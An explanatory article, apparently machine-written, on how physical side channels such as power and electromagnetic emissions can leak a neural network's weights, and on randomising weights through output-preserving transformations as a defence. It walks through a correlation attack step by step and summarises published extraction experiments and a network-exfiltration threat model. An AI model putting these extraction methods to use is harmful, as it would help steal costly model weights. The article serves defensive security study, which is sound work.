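# Randomising a model's computation with output-preserving transformations as a defence against physical side channels

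## How power, timing and electromagnetic emissions can reveal a model's weights

Output-preserving randomisation is a proposed defence for a neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network responds to any input. An engineer can reorder or rescale the network's internal units and adjust the next stage of the calculation to match, and every input will still give the same output. Some researchers have proposed making such changes randomly and repeatedly while a model is in service, so that someone who collects fragments of the weights over time gets pieces that do not fit together.

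The fragments could come from a side channel, a physical by-product of computation, such as power draw, timing or electromagnetic emission, that reveals information about the data inside the chip. Researchers have studied side channels since the 1990s, when the targets were secret keys in smartcards. Model weights are a newer and valuable target. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate that training large models of the GPT-4 kind costs more than $100 million. Whether randomisation would protect the weights depends on how the attacks work, particularly on what has to stay the same between measurements.

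### Weights, neurons and inference

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias b), and applies a fixed function f to the total:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function f is the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. A layer's outputs, called its activations, become the next layer's inputs. Each neuron has its own row of weights, so a layer's weights form a matrix, and running the layer amounts to multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs.

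Running a trained network on new input is called inference, and every inference uses the same weights. A large language model makes one pass through all its layers for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, so the chip's arithmetic units process the same weight matrices about 500 times to produce a 500-token answer.

A chip computes a long sum in steps. It multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total, called a partial sum, and repeats, writing each partial sum to a small storage cell called a register. A GPU, the parallel processor that runs most large models, computes thousands of these sums at once. Most attacks target partial sums because each one differs from the last by the contribution of only one or a few weights.

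### Why emissions depend on data

Chips hold numbers as patterns of 0s and 1s. Switching a wire or storage cell between the two takes a little energy, so the current a chip draws varies with the data passing through it, and that current radiates an electromagnetic field. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that this dependence on data is inherent to the circuits rather than a design flaw, so a designer cannot simply remove it.

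An attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that turns a data value into a predicted measurement. The simplest is the Hamming-weight model, which assumes that power or emission rises in proportion to the number of 1-bits in the value, called its Hamming weight. For example, 13 is 00001101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 3. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) explains why this model suits a small microcontroller. Such a chip sets all the lines of its data bus to 0 before every instruction, so loading a value takes energy for each line that has to rise to 1.

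A variant called the Hamming-distance model, which counts the bits that flip when a new value overwrites an old one, often fits GPUs better. Replacing 13 (00001101) with 7 (00000111), for example, flips two bits. *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020) reports that, in a simulation of an accelerator streaming an image classifier's weights, energy use rose almost linearly with the total number of bit flips in the weight sequence. In the paper's toy example, two arrangements of one weight matrix give the same result, but one causes twice as many flips as the other. An output-preserving change can therefore alter the physical signal, which is a minimum requirement for the defence.

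The data being processed also affects how much power data-centre GPUs draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) collects several measurements of this effect. Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on an Nvidia A100 and found that random values drew 67% more power on average than fixed values. Gregersen and colleagues varied the distribution and bit patterns of the values and saw power change by almost 40% on the A100, then repeated some of the tests on the H100 and two other GPUs. A likely cause, hypothesised in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), is that random inputs flip more bits from one clock cycle to the next. These measurements are averages over whole matrix multiplications and fall far short of revealing a single weight.

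### Four observers

How much an attacker learns depends on where the attacker stands, and four positions cover most of the literature.

An observer who only times the model's responses can learn a good deal when the model runs on a slow microcontroller. Batina and colleagues measured about 6 microseconds for the activation function ReLU and about 185 for tanh, whose running time also varied widely with its input. Timing reveals much less on AI accelerators. Lee and colleagues explain that dedicated circuits finish these operations in a fixed number of cycles, which leaves only coarse patterns such as the total time for a layer. In Gregersen's main A100 tests, the average running time stayed constant to the microsecond even as the power changed. Bhalachandra's random matrices ran about 4% slower near the chip's power limit, so the values can affect timing in some conditions. None of the experiments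 described below recovered weights from timing alone.

A power observer records the current that the chip or board draws, many times a second or even many millions of times. This usually requires physical access, but Lee and colleagues describe remote attacks that use software interfaces meant for power monitoring, or measuring circuits that one tenant places on a reconfigurable chip shared with another. The recording is a sum over everything the chip is doing, so all the parallel calculations are mixed together.

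A probe observer holds a small electromagnetic probe over the chip, or over a component next to it, and picks up activity in one region more strongly than activity elsewhere. Most weight extraction on GPUs has used this kind of access. An antenna a metre away gives a much weaker form of this access.

The memory observer reads the data itself, from the memory chips or from the bus that connects them to the processor, and needs no leakage model. Lee and colleagues describe tapping the bus and reading the chips shortly after the power goes off, while they still hold their contents. Many data-centre GPUs now have their memory in the same package as the processor. This rules out tapping the bus between them, so some security analyses treat that memory as trustworthy.

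### A correlation attack, step by step

The correlation attack is the standard way to recover secret values from power or electromagnetic measurements. The attacker records many traces, each showing power or emissions over time while the device computes. They then predict the leakage that each guess at a secret value would cause, and keep the guess that best matches the traces.

Suppose the secret is one 8-bit weight w, and the chip multiplies it by an input x that the attacker knows. The attacker feeds in different inputs, records a trace for each, and looks at the moment when the chip writes the product x·w to a register. The table applies the Hamming-weight model to two of the 256 possible weights, 5 and 7, for five inputs. The last column gives invented measurements, in arbitrary units, from a device whose true weight is 5.

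| Known input x | 5·x in binary | 1-bits if w = 5 | 7·x in binary | 1-bits if w = 7 | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1111 | 4 | 10101 | 3 | 18.3 |
| 9 | 101101 | 4 | 111111 | 6 | 17.8 |
| 13 | 1000001 | 2 | 1011011 | 5 | 14.4 |
| 11 | 110111 | 5 | 1001101 | 4 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 11001 | 3 | 100011 | 3 | 16.1 |

The attacker then compares each column of predictions h with the measurements t, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

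r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

where h̄ and t̄ are averages. The coefficient is 1 when the two columns rise and fall exactly together and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the guess 5 it comes to 0.99, and for the guess 7 to −0.16. The attacker does not need to know how many units of power one bit costs, or what the rest of the chip consumes, provided that the rest does not vary in step with the predictions.

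After finding w₁, the attacker knows the first partial sum and can guess w₂ from the next one, and so on along the row. Guessing the weights in turn makes the search feasible, because nine 8-bit weights then require only 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates, instead of the 2⁷² combinations possible if they were guessed together. Once the attacker has a whole layer, they can calculate its outputs and use them as the known inputs to the next layer.

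In real attacks, the correct weight may correlate at 0.1 or less, and it then takes thousands or millions of traces to distinguish it from the wrong ones. Some guesses also stay tied, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are 1s. A weight of 10 would therefore produce the same predictions as 5. In *SoK*, a survey of neural-network extraction through physical side channels, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) note this kind of ambiguity and add that the Hamming-distance model can give better results when a partial sum changes.

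The procedure assumes that every trace uses the same weight at the same moment. The column for 5 lists the bit counts expected if all five runs used that weight. If the chip had used a weight of 7 in the third and fourth runs, the true bit counts would have been 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The correlation for the guess 5 would then fall from 1 to −0.31, even with no measurement noise and even though three of the five runs used 5. Over a long series of traces, a weight that is present only some of the time would still correlate, but more weakly, and the attacker would need more traces to detect it.

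Randomisation is meant to break the attacker's assumption that the same weight is processed at the same moment in every trace. Shuffling changes the timing by running independent operations in a new random order each time. Masking, which splits each secret value into random shares, and repeatedly transforming the model's weights both change the values being processed. Timing on GPUs already varies a little because their clocks drift and their schedulers do not start each group of calculations at a fixed time. Attackers have coped with this by realigning the traces and averaging over neighbouring clock cycles. Their success is little evidence that these methods would work against deliberate randomisation, which can move an operation much further in time.

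The number of traces an attacker needs to recover the weights determines roughly how long the weights must stay unchanged for the attack to work. If the defender changes the weights sooner, the attacker will have too few traces, unless they can combine what they learned before the change with what they learn afterwards.

### What experiments have extracted

Batina and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration of such an attack on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. They opened the chip package, held a probe near the processor and fed the network random inputs that they knew. Distinguishing the right value of a weight from the wrong ones took about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and about twice as many on the ARM chip. They recovered the weights only to a limited precision, but their copy of a handwriting classifier with four hidden layers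 of 200 neurons scored 98.15%, compared with 98.16% for the original. An image classifier with 8-bit weights took 10,000 to 50,000 traces, depending on which intermediate result they targeted, and the copy scored within half a percentage point of the original's 78.47%. They could reuse one set of traces for several layers, which works only if the weights stay the same throughout the set.

The first extraction of weights from a GPU came four years later, in *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers attacked two small Nvidia boards for cameras and robots, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heatsinks, placed a probe between capacitors beside the chip, and used an identical device beforehand to find where in the trace each weight leaked. From the Jetson Nano they recovered 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of an image network, using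 up to 20 million traces and ten days of recording. From the Orin Nano they recovered 316 parameters in one layer, using at most 3 million traces. The weights in the Jetson Nano test were random numbers the researchers had chosen, so it was a fair test of reading values off the chip but did not demonstrate the theft of a product's weights.

In practice, the researchers could not recover the weights of later layers on the Orin Nano, because each partial sum depended on four 8-bit weights at once. That gave 2³² combinations to test, unless the attacker could make three of the four inputs zero. The researchers judged that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

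*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these attacks and the most relevant to current hardware. It targeted Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units that perform most of the computation when a GPU runs a large model. In a near-field experiment, the researchers placed a probe directly over an Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They chose the inputs so that only one unknown weight mattered at a time.

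*Kraken* partly turned the GPU's parallelism, which should have made the attack harder, to the attacker's advantage. A single Tensor Core instruction in this network multiplied the same weights by 16 different inputs, so *Kraken* added up the predicted bit flips for all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. The paper gives the average number of traces this required as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. A convolutional network also applies each weight to many parts of an image, so *Kraken* then combined leakage from different moments in the same trace. With three moments combined, the correct value of the example weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

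This result affects how often a defender would have to change the weights. A language model multiplies every token in the prompt by the same weight matrices, so one inference can use each weight hundreds of times. Even if the operator re-randomised the weights before every inference, all those uses would expose the same version of them. It is not known how far an attacker could get with a single trace. The best attack in *Kraken* used 48 multiplications by a weight in each trace (16 at each of three moments) and still needed about 10,000 traces.

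Horvath and colleagues tested a far-field attack on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass in between. They recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group and tried to recover the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They did this once in each of three matrices, and the correct value ranked first in one, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The results show leakage at a distance, but Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting it "is not yet practical". The averaging also depends on repeating the identical calculation 500 times, so changing the weights between repetitions would weaken this attack before the correlation step.

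### The gap at the data centre

None of these experiments extracted weights from a data-centre accelerator or recovered a complete layer of a large language model. In their BarraCUDA paper, Horvath and colleagues discuss larger GPUs but do not test one. Such a chip has many more processing blocks than a Jetson, and they suggest that an attacker would have to locate the blocks, scan each for useful activity and perhaps run several probes in parallel.

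Scale is another obstacle. Once the traces were aligned, the BarraCUDA analysis took about five minutes for each 8-bit weight. At that rate, a billion weights would take some 9,500 years on one machine. The work divides easily among many machines, and better leakage models should speed it up, but the largest models have far more than a billion weights. Errors may also build up across layers. In simulations that Horváth and colleagues ran for their survey, small inaccuracies in the recovered weights did more damage to networks with more layers. However, an attacker does not always need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Kraken* points out that an attacker who has the public model needs only the extra weights.

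The attacks also assume conditions that may not hold for a hosted service. According to the survey, an attacker extracting weights knows the architecture and the exact inputs, owns an identical device to practise on, and faces no countermeasures. A commercial service often processes requests from several customers in one batch, so an attacking customer would know only part of the input. *Kraken*'s leakage tests on Llama instead filled each batch with copies of a single input. Language models also turn every token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, so an attacker cannot zero out inconvenient inputs as in the near-field experiment. In Llama on the RTX 4090, each result written to a register combined eight 16-bit weights. Guessing all eight together would mean trying 2¹²⁸ combinations. *Kraken* describes a shortcut that reduces this to at most 2⁴⁴ for each weight, but it requires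 holding the other seven products constant.

These obstacles make extraction from a data-centre GPU look much harder than anything published so far, but they are not evidence that such chips are safe. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that manufacturers release new AI hardware, including Tensor Cores, before anyone fully understands its side-channel weaknesses. Over seven years, experiments have moved from an 8-bit microcontroller to Tensor Cores. The published trace counts come from academic groups with an oscilloscope and a few probes.

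## Transformations of the weights that leave the outputs unchanged

The proposed defence switches between sets of weights that give the same outputs. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, worked out the possibilities for transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. They define an invariant as a change from weights θ to weights θ′ for which

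f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x

where f(x; θ) is the output of the network with weights θ on input x. Such a change is a functional invariant, and any weights that an engineer can reach from the original through functional invariants are equivalent weights.

Most functional invariants multiply one weight matrix by some matrix M and a later weight matrix by its inverse, M⁻¹. The two cancel only if M commutes with the operations the network performs in between. Modern transformers have several such operations, and each one narrows the choice of M.

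### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Consider two layers with an activation function f between them:

y = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds the weights that the next layer applies to that neuron's output. If the engineer moves the rows and columns together, every neuron still sends its output to the right place. In matrix form, let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse is its transpose, Pᵀ. The new weights are:

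W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

The activation function acts on each number separately, so reordering the numbers before it gives the same result as reordering them after it: f(Pz) = P f(z). The second layer therefore receives P f(W₁x + b₁), and the Pᵀ in its new weights restores the original order.

Rescaling relies on a property of ReLU. Multiplying a total by a positive number a multiplies the result by a as well: ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). The engineer can therefore multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights by a and divide its outgoing weights by a. If D is a diagonal matrix holding one positive factor for each neuron, the new weights are:

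W₁′ = DW₁, b₁′ = Db₁, W₂′ = W₂D⁻¹

A small network shows both changes at once. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

W₁ = [[1, −2], [3, 1]], W₂ = [2, −1]

Multiply the weights into the first neuron by 4 and those into the second by 0.5, divide their outgoing weights by the same factors, and then swap the two neurons. This gives:

W₁′ = [[1.5, 0.5], [4, −8]], W₂′ = [−2, 0.5]

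The table follows the input (3, 1) through both versions.

| Step | Original weights | Transformed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the top neuron | 1·3 + (−2)·1 = 1 | 1.5·3 + 0.5·1 = 5 |
| Total of the bottom neuron | 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 | 4·3 + (−8)·1 = 4 |
| After ReLU | 1 and 10 | 5 and 4 |
| Output | 2·1 + (−1)·10 = −8 | (−2)·5 + 0.5·4 = −8 |

The outputs also agree when ReLU replaces a negative total with zero. For the input (1, 1), one neuron gives zero in each version and both outputs are −4. A negative factor would not work. For the input (3, 1), multiplying the original second neuron by −1 would change its total from 10 to −10. ReLU would replace that with zero, and the output would be 2 instead of −8.

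Although the outputs match, the chip handles different intermediate values, which should disrupt a correlation attack. It now multiplies the first input by 1.5 instead of 1, and the first total it writes is 5 instead of 1.

Current language models rarely use plain ReLU layers. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes the usual replacement, SwiGLU, in which one set of neurons acts as a gate on another:

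y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Reordering still works if the engineer applies the same permutation to all three matrices. Rescaling the gate fails because SiLU's output does not scale in proportion to its input. For example, SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(2) is about 1.76, more than twice as much.

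The up-projection, W_up, has no activation function, so an engineer can multiply any of its rows by a factor and divide the matching column of W_down by the same factor. The factor can even be negative, which a ReLU would not allow. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling to make a model easier to compress.

A rotation mixes neurons together, so it cannot be moved from one side of the gate to the other without changing the output. Bento and Seabra (2026) explain in *GaugeQuant* that SiLU and entry-by-entry multiplication treat each position separately, whereas a rotation blends them. They can build the inverse rotation into W_down, but the chip has to perform the rotation itself during every inference. In a gated layer with the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, this extra step added 3.2–5.1% to the running time. They limited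 the increase by rotating the neurons in separate blocks of 64.

### Changing coordinates inside attention

Between the gated layers, a transformer has attention layers, which let each token collect information from other tokens. An attention layer turns each token's vector x into three shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much each value contributes to a weighted average. A final matrix, W_O, converts that average into the layer's output. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrices.

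The network uses queries and keys only through their dot products. An engineer can therefore choose any invertible matrix A and set:

W_Q′ = AW_Q, W_K′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K

Multiplying the query q by an invertible matrix A and the key k by (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves their score unchanged, because (Aq)·((A⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀk = q·k. For example, q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1) give a score of 5. With A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

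Most recent models restrict this freedom by using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode each token's position in the text. RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a rate specific to that pair. If Θₘ denotes the rotation for position m, the score becomes (Θₘq)·(Θₙk), and the matrix A now cancels only if it commutes with these rotations.

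Only matrices that rotate each pair separately through some angle and scale it by some factor s can do this. *QuantMLA* (2026) gives a short proof. Two rotations of the same plane give the same result in either order, and a uniform scaling can be applied before or after either of them. The engineer therefore rotates the query pair and the key pair through the same angle and multiplies one by s and the other by 1/s. The shared rotation doesn't change the dot product, and the two factors cancel. Van Breugel and colleagues' theorem also allows reflections, such as swapping the two numbers in a pair, but a reflection reverses the direction of the positional rotation and so changes the score.

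For a head whose queries have 128 numbers, an unrestricted A has 16,384 adjustable entries, but with RoPE the engineer can choose only 64 angles and 64 scale factors. Bento and Seabra leave the query–key rotations out of their method because the rotations have too few parameters to be useful for compression. A defender can still use them, but because they act on pairs, they mix each row of weights with only one other row.

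Some models also normalise the queries and keys before applying RoPE, which further limits the transformations available. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor called a gain. Van Breugel and colleagues note that the pairwise rotations do not commute with multiplication by the gains, so they work only in models whose query–key normalisation has no gains. Even in those models, all the pairs must share one scale factor, because scaling some pairs more than others would change the root-mean-square size that the normalisation divides by.

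Values and outputs are much less restricted. RoPE does not touch the values, and a weighted average of transformed values is the transformed average. For any invertible matrix B, the engineer can set:

W_V′ = BW_V, W_O′ = W_O B⁻¹

Van Breugel and colleagues state that this works in all standard attention layers. Bento and Seabra use only rotations here, which preserve the lengths of vectors. A badly chosen B can make some numbers very large and others very small, and the resulting rounding errors may no longer be negligible.

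In grouped-query attention, which *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* describes as a major trend, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. All the query heads in a group must therefore use the same A and B, so a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key–value heads allows 8 independent choices of each instead of 32. The engineer can also reorder the heads, as long as each group moves as a unit along with the matching columns of W_O.

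### Rotating the residual stream

A transformer layer calculates an adjustment to the vector it receives, adds it to that vector, and passes the sum to the next layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so an engineer who changes its coordinates has to change them everywhere in the model.

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. If the stream carries Rx instead of x, each matrix that writes to the stream must be multiplied by R on the left, and each matrix that reads from it must be multiplied by the inverse, Rᵀ, on the right. The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, must produce rotated vectors, and the final output matrix must undo the rotation.

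Layers normally read the stream through a normalisation step, which R has to pass through. It can pass through RMSNorm without gains because rotating a vector leaves its root-mean-square size unchanged, so rotating the vector and then dividing by that size gives the same result as dividing first. Gains would break this equality, but the engineer can first multiply them into the next weight matrix and set them all to 1. Van Breugel and colleagues credit this method to Ashkboos and colleagues, who used it to merge a rotation into a language model's weights without adding any work at run time.

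LayerNorm, an older normalisation, subtracts the average of a vector's entries before dividing by their spread. Most rotations change that average, so rotating a vector before LayerNorm usually gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and rotating that by 90 degrees gives (−1, −1). Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−4, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, 1). Permutations give the same result before or after LayerNorm, because reordering the entries changes neither their average nor their spread. Fernandez and colleagues describe permuting the residual stream in this way and reordering the gains and every connected matrix to match.

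An engineer can also multiply one normalisation gain by a factor and divide the matching column of each matrix that takes the scaled values as input by the same factor, which leaves the output unchanged. This doesn't work if the engineer has merged the gains into the weights to allow a rotation, because the rotation requires every gain to stay at 1.

Fernandez and colleagues point out that all these changes multiply weight matrices from the left or right, so an engineer can apply them together. The table shows the result for a transformer with RoPE, grouped-query attention, a gated layer and RMSNorm, after the gains are merged. It assumes that queries and keys are not normalised. T is the query–key matrix A restricted to pairwise rotations and scalings.

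| Weight matrix | Equivalent version | How often the engineer can choose anew |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table E | RE | R: once for the whole model |
| Query W_Q | T W_Q Rᵀ | T: once per key–value head |
| Key W_K | (T⁻¹)ᵀ W_K Rᵀ | Same T as the queries |
| Value W_V | B W_V Rᵀ | B: once per key–value head |
| Attention output W_O | R W_O B⁻¹ | Same B as the values |
| Gate W_gate | P W_gate Rᵀ | P: once per layer |
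| Up-projection W_up | P D W_up Rᵀ | D: once per layer |
| Down-projection W_down | R W_down D⁻¹ Pᵀ | Same P and D |
| Final output W_out | W_out Rᵀ | Same R as the embedding |

Without R, the gate has the least protection, because the transformation only reorders its rows and leaves the weights in them unchanged.

### Exact on paper, approximate on a chip

The algebra is exact for numbers with unlimited precision, but a chip rounds after almost every step, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In the 16-bit floating-point format FP16, neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s together first, then adding the result to 2,048, gives 2,050. Reordering neurons changes the order of the sums in the next layer, so it can change the result slightly. Graphics processors usually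 keep running totals at higher precision than the weights, which reduces these differences but does not remove them.

Scaling by a power of two avoids the problem. A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent that gives a power of two, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. Multiplying by 4 adds 2 to the exponent and changes nothing else, so the result is exact unless it becomes too large or too small for the format. Both factors in the worked example, 4 and 0.5, are powers of two. However, the defender leaves the sign and mantissa bits unrandomised, which make up 11 of the 16 bits in FP16 and 8 of the 16 in bfloat16, which has a longer exponent and a shorter mantissa. Multiplying by 3 would alter the mantissa of many weights, but the matching division by 3 usually requires rounding.

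Fernandez and colleagues measured the combined effect of such errors on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights in 16-bit precision. They ran the original and transformed models on 1,000 sequences of 256 tokens from Wikipedia and counted how often the two disagreed on the most likely next token. The scale factors ranged from 0.1 to 10.

| Transformation | Predicted tokens that changed |
|---|---|
| Reordering neurons and attention heads | 0.20% |
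| Rotating query–key pairs | 0.18% |
| Scaling normalisation gains and the next matrices | 0.24% |
| All three | 1.77% |

The combined figure is almost three times the sum of the separate ones, so rounding errors can compound when an engineer combines several changes. Rounding errors also grow as the text gets longer. With 1,024-token sequences, the scaled model's predictions differed from the original's on 2.5% of final tokens. Fernandez and colleagues do not regard this as a loss of quality, because the changed predictions were still likely continuations.

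For an operator, the larger effect would be on reproducibility. Both models in the experiment were given the same fixed text, but a model writing an answer builds on its own earlier tokens, so one different token can change everything after it. If each token independently had a 0.20% chance of changing after a reordering, about 40% of 256-token answers would differ somewhere, and with a 1.77% chance, about 99% would. The true shares may be lower, because models' predictions are often more certain on their own text than on Wikipedia. Errors could also build up if the operator repeatedly transforms a model during service, unless each transformation starts from a copy of the original weights.

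A quantised model stores each weight as a small integer, with one scale factor shared by a whole row or group of weights. Integer sums are the same in any order, so reordering can be exact as long as the weights that share a scale factor stay together. Rescaling a neuron may leave its incoming integers unchanged. If each row has its own scale factor, multiplying the row by 4 only multiplies that factor by 4.

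Rotations work poorly with quantised weights, because rotating a vector of integers rarely gives integers. Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83), which rounds to (1, 3). Rotating that back gives about (2.83, 1.41) instead of (3, 1). An operator would therefore have to keep a high-precision copy of the weights, then rotate and quantise it again for each new rotation.

Bento and Seabra's results show that the operator's choice of rotation matters a lot. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. At 16-bit precision, their rotated version of LLaMA-2 7B and an otherwise identical unrotated one both scored 4.08. After they quantised the weights to 4 bits, the unrotated model scored 13.22 and the rotated one 5.45. They tested only one passage of 2,048 tokens, so the exact figures mean little, but the two versions clearly stopped being equivalent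 once the weights were rounded.

In that experiment, training had selected the rotation to make quantisation easier, whereas a defender would draw one at random. Van Breugel and colleagues report that earlier work on a method called SpinQuant found that different random rotations of one widely used type lead to very different performance after quantisation. A defender who drew a new rotation at intervals might therefore see the model's quality vary between draws, and would need to test each version before using it.

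### Watermarks, error protection and hidden malware

Fernandez and colleagues developed their invariants to trace leaked models. A company gives each customer an equivalent copy whose transformations encode the customer's identity. If a copy leaks, the company compares it with the original to recover the transformations and identify the customer. Transforming the 7-billion-weight model took between 2.7 and 7.4 seconds for each type of invariant on two ordinary server processors. A 70-billion-weight model took 37 seconds for the permutations, 17.5 for the scaling and 106 for the query–key rotations. At these speeds, the weights could probably be changed regularly, although the experiment did not involve a model in service.

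The same algebra lets a customer who knows the method erase the identity from the watermark by applying new transformations that leave the model's outputs unchanged. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by tying the watermark to products of queries and keys, which the transformations of W_Q and W_K do not change. Before reading the watermark, the model's owner undoes any reordering of the embedding table by matching the table's parts to the most similar parts of the original. This requires having the original, which a thief measuring a chip would not have.

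*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses permutations for a different purpose, to protect a model with 1-bit weights when it runs on low-power memory that sometimes flips bits. The researchers reordered the weight matrices to gather the most important weights in the first few rows and columns, and gave only those extra error protection. In simulations, this recovered most of the accuracy lost when up to 10% of the bits flipped.

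The use of these transformations closest to the proposed defence is to disrupt malware hidden in a model file. Attackers can encode a malicious program in the weights with little effect on the model's accuracy, and a small piece of code later reads the weights in order and reassembles the program. MaleficNet adds error correction so that the hidden program survives further training and moderate pruning (setting small weights to zero). Reordering the neurons leaves the model working but puts the hidden program's bits in the wrong places.

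*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) tested this on four image classifiers and Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Reordering the language model's neurons and groups of attention heads moved about 60% of its parameters. MaleficNet can recover its program only if the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how clearly the program stands out from the ordinary weights, is at least 1. For nine malware samples, the ratio was between 6.9 and 7.8 before reordering and below zero afterwards.

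Reordering reduced accuracy very little. Three of the four image classifiers kept exactly the same accuracy, and the fourth lost 0.002 percentage points. On a question-answering test, Llama scored 18.09 out of 100 before reordering and 18.01 after, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over ten runs. Llama's low starting score makes this a weak test of whether reordering harms a capable language model, but the result, together with Fernandez and colleagues' token counts, suggests the harm is slight.

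Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, obtained the same protection on five sizes of ResNet, a family of image classifiers, with no loss of accuracy. They permuted only one layer at a time and restored the original order of its outputs at run time, which made the models 26–48% slower. They note that permuting the next layer's weights to match, as the functional invariants described above do, would avoid nearly all of this slowdown.

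Both experiments succeeded because the malware had to find particular bits in a known order, so disturbing that order was enough to stop it. But a thief who wants a working model doesn't need the original order. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also describe how malware authors could adapt, by sorting the weights by value before hiding the program and again before reading it. Any reordering in between would then make no difference.

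## Proposals to keep changing the weights of a running model

A thief who copies a whole model at once gets a working model, whichever equivalent version the operator is running. Changing the weights repeatedly can therefore help only against a thief who collects them a few at a time.

The proposals that build on this idea are meant to stop thieves who break into a server and smuggle the weights out over its network connection. Extending the idea to attacks that measure power or electromagnetic emissions relies on a different argument.

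### Weights that leak out over a network

The idea seems to go back to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who described it in a December 2023 document titled "Gauge transformations for securing model inference". In physics, a gauge transformation changes how a system is described without changing anything observable. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) credits Shlegeris with the idea, works it out in more detail, and classes it as a moving-target defence, one that keeps changing the system so that what an attacker learns soon becomes unusable.

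Their attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access and cannot leave with a USB drive. The attacker has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collect them through fake user accounts. The number of days this takes is:

T = M·c / (E·N·s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, up to 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and one hidden bit in every ten. With those figures the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days if the attacker shrinks the weights to 1/32 of their size. If every user also receives one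 image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days.

The defence relies on the theft taking a long time. Every Δ minutes, a scheduler draws new random rotations for the query–key and value–output matrices in the attention layers, wipes the GPU's memory and loads the rotated weights. If the operator did this once a day, the thief in the 188-day case would end up with pieces of 188 versions, each piece about half a percent of the compressed model. Brown and colleagues claim, without proof, that as the number of versions approaches the number of neurons in the model, the thief would face the full cost of training the model from scratch. They also describe a way around the defence, canonicalisation, in which the thief converts every version to one standard form before sending it out, and they conclude that the defence is insufficient on its own.

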